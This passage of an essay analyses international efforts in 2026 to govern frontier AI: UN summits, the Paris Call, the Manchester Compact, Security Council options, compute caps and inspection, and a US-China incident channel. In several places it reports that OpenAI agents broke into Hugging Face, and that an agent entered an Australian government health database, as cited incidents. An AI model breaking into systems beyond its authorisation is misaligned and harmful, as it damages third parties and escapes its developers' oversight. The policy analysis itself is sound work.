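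Kerry has been right about testing so far, since the national institutes have the staff and the agreements. His confidence in the surrounding forums looks less justified. The Paris and New Delhi summits moved away from safety. At Évian in June 2026, G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process, the source of the G7's code of conduct for developers and one of Kerry's main examples of progress. Kerry and his colleagues reported general agreement at an expert meeting the following month that independent evaluators are needed beyond the government institutes. One speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra, the coordinating job that Kerry had wanted to leave to others.

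### Does access compete with safety?

Kerry also disputed the Advisory Body's figure of 118 countries that took part in none of the seven AI initiatives it sampled. He said that developing countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Chile took part in other forums, and that all UN members had helped adopt UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports a newer figure from Guterres, who said that 111 of the countries at the July 2026 Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This is harder to defend than the Advisory Body's figure, because the UNESCO process alone makes it doubtful.

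The case for including these countries does not depend on either number. Oweke explains that many developing countries have spent years trying to correct international tax and debt arrangements they consider unfair, and that they want a part in AI governance early, before they depend on technology and rules that others developed.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities in Geneva.

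The co-chairs' list of where delegations were converging was rather different. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives four areas:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks
- the divides in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular
- the need for international cooperation

Red lines, frontier models and loss of control are all missing. When 163 delegations look for common ground in two days, they find it on capacity-building, so that agenda does compete with safety for attention. Some participants in the expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised were more hopeful, because the Panel's report had at least extended the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety.

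Supporters of capacity-building reply that countries must be able to test AI systems to be safe from them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that many countries cannot test foreign models or prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. He cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The Panel's brief on capacity-building, published on 22 November, highlights the value of countries testing systems in their own languages. According to allAfrica, models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

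How well local testing protects a country depends on the danger. It clearly helps against ordinary failures, such as a health chatbot that gives bad advice in a local language. It may also help everyone against misuse. If a model's safeguards fail in a less common language, an attacker anywhere can translate a request into that language, and a tester in Nairobi may find the weakness before one in London does. But local testing would not have helped against the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. A small country needs early warning of runaway agents and people who can defend its networks against them.

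Richer countries have similar gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were for frontier risks. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report recommends making evaluation tools, methods and case studies available to more countries, which would serve both agendas cheaply.

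McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that spreading AI strengthens the companies that already dominate it. A government can have local firms build a data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A UN fund for AI could deepen that dependence if the same companies supplied its computing power and training. This is a strong objection to subsidising the use of AI, but a weaker one to paying for testers, because they give a government more reliable evidence than the seller's own claims. Testers would be less independent, however, if the developers they test also paid for their computers.

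### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados tried to combine the two agendas at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. The organisers left out military uses of AI and planned no negotiated outcome.

Guterres asked member states to start work on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, basic transparency requirements, and common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards. It would also include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put the framework into practice. Gill stressed that it was "not a treaty" and not regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems.

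Guterres wants states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold them to that deadline. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, falls about halfway through that period. Common approaches to testing look achievable by then, since the Network could supply a draft. Independent evaluation is much harder, because a voluntary framework cannot make an unwilling developer give evaluators access to its model.

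Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. Small states could split the cost and use the pools to test open-weight models, including in local languages. The pools would help much less with testing the leading closed models, which run on computers their developers control. The summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

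Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most specific demand. An interviewer asked whether a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both and wanted to make the power to stop using a product a condition of buying it.

A buyer could write that condition into a contract without waiting for a UN agreement. The condition would let Barbados shut down a faulty service in its own hospitals or banks, but not an agent attacking from a server abroad or a model that someone had already downloaded. Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could decline the sale. Developers would find it harder to refuse a standard clause that many governments insisted on, and the new framework could include one.

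### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Other governments are pursuing similar aims outside the UN. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He wants market access to depend on companies accepting the call's principles. Finland and Norway have issued a separate call for control of frontier models, and Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

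A week after Bridgetown, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control.

| Initiative | Led by | Support by early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | The UN Secretary-General | A call from Bridgetown to begin discussions | Common testing, transparency, independent evaluation, help for poorer countries |
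| Paris Call for AI Security | France | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Security principles, which Macron would tie to market access |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | 32 states and the European Commission | Control of frontier models |
| Manchester Compact | Britain | A British proposal, for negotiation in 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use |

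Unlike the UN's framework, the Paris Call is signed by people who run AI companies and can let testers in. Macron's condition would also influence developers more than Mottley's, because they have more to lose in large markets. The Manchester Compact is close to Guterres's framework in content, but Britain would negotiate it in a forum that includes the United States and China and leaves out most of the 118 countries.

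A sensible division of labour would have the smaller groups settle the terms of access with developers, and the UN share the results with everyone else and help them respond. That would work only if the texts are consistent. If French, British and UN officials each define an independent check differently, a developer can choose the easiest one to pass.

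## Whether the UN can agree and enforce limits on frontier AI

The Paris Call, the Manchester Compact and Guterres's framework depend on developers and governments choosing to take part. Only the Security Council can bind an unwilling state. It held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI on 23 September 2026.

### What the Council heard

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. A United Nations transcript describes another, in December 2024, as a signature event of the American presidency of the Council. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, concluded that the Council no longer had to ask whether AI affects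 international security, only how to respond.

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises France's argument that the Council should be involved because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This argument covers misuse well but loss of control less well, because a runaway agent need not involve any hostile state or group. But the Council has stretched the idea of a threat to peace before, applying it in 2014 to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which had no aggressor, although it imposed no sanctions.

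Four outside speakers made requests, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported in some detail.

| Speaker | Rules and standards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Panel | International agreements that promote AI which is safe by design | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Fast reporting and classification, and secure channels for sharing threats |
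| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Narrow bans, such as on using AI to develop biological weapons; common tests; ways to verify commitments | Notification of incidents that matter for global security |
| Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosure | Mandatory sharing of full records of what an agent did |

All four wanted better incident reporting, and none is reported to have asked for a cap on training. Altman came close when he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. That would be a real limit if someone other than the developer judged the evidence. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He went further than Altman on verification.

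### What Washington and Beijing want

The American delegate told the Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The delegate also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took a milder tone, accepting that countries would talk about AI but warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That same week, President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

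Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies are isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. But a permanent member can block a Security Council resolution alone, so isolation does little to weaken its position there. A better reason for hope is that American policy has changed before. The United States now warns against global governance, but less than two years earlier, under a different president, it convened the Security Council to discuss AI.

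At the September 2026 meeting, China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In July 2025 China also proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

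Safety may not be China's main motive. Strict global rules would first constrain the American companies that lead the field. Partnerships and shared standards could win Chinese firms customers, and a UN process with one vote per country suits a government with many partners. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models played a part in cyberattacks. A Chinese offer could still be useful, since states often sign useful agreements for selfish reasons. Beijing's willingness to let foreign inspectors into its own laboratories would be a better test of such an offer than its motives.

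### Following one limit through the UN

Suppose France proposed a rule that no developer may start a training run of more than, say, 10²⁷ arithmetic operations until an outside body has approved its safety plan. The rule would apply to American and Chinese companies alike.

In the Security Council, France would first need members to agree that such training threatens the peace. It might get nine votes for that, but the United States, under its present policy, would veto the resolution. If a later American government changed its mind, China would examine the proposed cap closely, because a cap at the level of the best American models could stop Chinese developers from catching up. China would find a cap well above that level easier to accept, but it would do less for safety.

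After a veto, the matter would move to the General Assembly, which since 2022 has met within ten working days of every veto to debate it. The Assembly could recommend the same limit by a two-thirds majority. Russia's November draft, which was far less demanding, won only 58 per cent of the votes in committee. Even if the new limit won much more support, the United States could lawfully ignore it because it would only be a recommendation.

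The Assembly could also start negotiations on a treaty. It did so for nuclear weapons, and in July 2017 a UN conference voted 122 to one to adopt a treaty banning them. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined. The treaty's supporters say it builds a norm against the weapons, and it may do so over decades. Frontier AI is developing too quickly for such a slow process to help much, and a treaty on frontier training would cover very little of it without the United States and China.

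A narrower rule might get through the Council. In 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The permanent members could agree because none of them wanted to arm such groups. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would appeal to them for the same reason, but it would add little for states in the Biological Weapons Convention, which have already renounced these weapons. Requiring governments to make developers test and maintain safeguards against such use would add more, but it would also meet American resistance sooner because it would regulate American companies.

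The Security Council can act quickly. It adopted sweeping, binding rules on terrorist financing 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which weakens the Stimson Center's complaint that the UN is trying to govern algorithms with procedures from the age of telegrams. The Center's criticism of the Council's permanent membership, which still reflects the world of 1945, is stronger. Disagreement among the five permanent members holds the Council up on AI, and faster procedures would not resolve it.

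### Is there already a legal duty?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a failure to act against a grave danger. If this is right, a government that leaves frontier developers alone is already breaking international law, and vetoing new UN limits would not remove its obligation.

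States disagree about whether the precautionary principle is a general legal rule or only a guide to policy, and the United States has long resisted treating it as a legal rule. The principle is also vague enough that a government could say voluntary testing satisfies it.

The General Assembly could help settle what international law requires of states on frontier AI by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. No permanent member of the Security Council can veto such a request. The Assembly did this on climate change, and in July 2025 the court found that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. An opinion on AI would not be binding and would probably take a couple of years, and the court would have less settled science to work with than it had on climate. But national judges and legislators could cite it, unlike a co-chairs'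 summary.

### Verification, access and penalties

If the limit on training passed anyway, someone would have to verify compliance, and computing power is the easiest thing to check. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of recent years, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 of them about 290 days. A site that large draws more than 100 megawatts, and its construction is visible in satellite images.

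Lower limits are much harder to police. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American safety organisation, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100 chips could reach that limit in a month and would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. The proposal therefore relies on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. As training methods improve, developers need less computation for the same result, so any limit would have to come down over time and would become harder to check.

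*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an inspector might check what chips have been used for. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. The inspector would rerun parts of the run and check whether the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors would also need to track the chips from the few factories that make them. This could catch a developer that trained a bigger model than it declared, but not one that tested its models carelessly. An inspector counting computing operations would have had no reason to notice the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

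Catching that sort of failure requires access to a company's logs, staff and unreleased models. If the Council ordered this access, each government would still have to pass a law requiring its companies to provide it. Developers would worry about exposing their trade secrets, and governments would suspect inspectors from rival states of spying.

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites despite the same fears, which is why people keep proposing an AI agency modelled on it. According to a 2023 United Nations University paper, no existing agency can simply be copied. That objection has merit for nuclear inspection, which deals with uranium, a scarce physical material. The comparison still works for chips, which are also physical and come from even fewer suppliers. It fails once a developer has trained a model, because a copy of the weights fits on a few disks.

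Inspection can do little without a penalty. When the International Atomic Energy Agency's board finds that a state has broken its nuclear commitments, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Council did so after such a report on Iran in 2006, when all five permanent members agreed. An AI agency would also refer its worst cases to the Council, but if the offender were American or Chinese, that country would probably veto any penalty.

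The strongest penalty available today is to cut off a developer's supply of chips, and the United States controls it. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No other state could do the same to an American developer. The threat may also be becoming less effective against China. Bessent reported that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it is allowed to buy, as it builds its own. He thought, though, that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

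### A treaty between the leading powers, or red lines for everyone

Scher and colleagues would therefore start with the United States and China. The two would lead a coalition, limit training and dangerous research, verify each other's compliance and bring in other countries. The agreement would thus begin with the countries where the developers are based. It would also demand the most from two governments that have little trust in each other, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Other countries would have to accept terms set by these two, the kind of arrangement that developing countries have spent years trying to undo at the UN.

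Other researchers want the agreement made through the UN. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Maria Ressa announced as world leaders gathered at the General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with robust enforcement. Ressa and Bengio both signed, months before they became co-chairs of a Panel that is not allowed to recommend policy. The deadline is weeks away, and governments will almost certainly miss it because of American opposition.

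Red lines are easier to explain to a president than a limit on the number of operations used in training, but harder to apply. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The Hugging Face agents carried out a cyberattack on their own, but the known damage was small, so OpenAI could argue with some justification that its agents had not crossed the line. A usable red line needs a threshold, a test and someone with authority to declare a breach, so it has the same problems as the limit on training.

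Chatham House's 2025 judgment that the new UN bodies are "mostly powerless" is well supported when it comes to limits on frontier AI. Some evidence also supports its hope that they might still shape agendas. The Panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents two days before the Council met, and Bengio could present the danger to 15 governments as something that had already happened.

### The US–China incident channel

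Two days after that meeting, Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington with an agreement to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China had announced a dialogue in May, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted at the time that Washington had issued no similar statement. In September both governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue.

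The next exchange was due in November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

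Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. China's foreign ministry reported Xi's call for coordination on AI security but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Press accounts of the meeting mention no separate session of the dialogue between officials and no sign that it is working. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

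The two powers may be able to manage without the UN, since they have most of the frontier developers and can talk to each other faster directly than through a committee. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that they need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis, and that two governments can form this habit more easily than 193.

But AI incidents also affect third countries. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The published terms would not have obliged the US to warn Australia. The channel also depends on developers reporting incidents to their own governments, and OpenAI took days to notice the Hugging Face intrusion.

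Nuclear history suggests how the UN could build on a hotline between two rivals. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not help the countries downwind of Chernobyl when a reactor there exploded in April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a convention under the International Atomic Energy Agency that requires a state to notify others quickly if an accident could spread radiation across borders. Both superpowers signed it, and governments were able to negotiate it quickly partly because it set no limits on reactors.

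An AI version would need the common definition of an incident that Bengio asked for, and the Panel could draft options for one without telling governments which to choose. The AI version would ask the United States to share information about accidents, which is much less than accepting a global regulator, though the Trump administration might still see it as a step towards one. The limit on autonomous military action that Bessent described would have to be handled elsewhere, because the Assembly excluded military AI from both the Panel's work and the Global Dialogue. The Security Council has no such restriction. Guterres's successor, who takes office in January 2027, could bring the next serious incident to the Council under Article 99 without waiting for a member state to ask.
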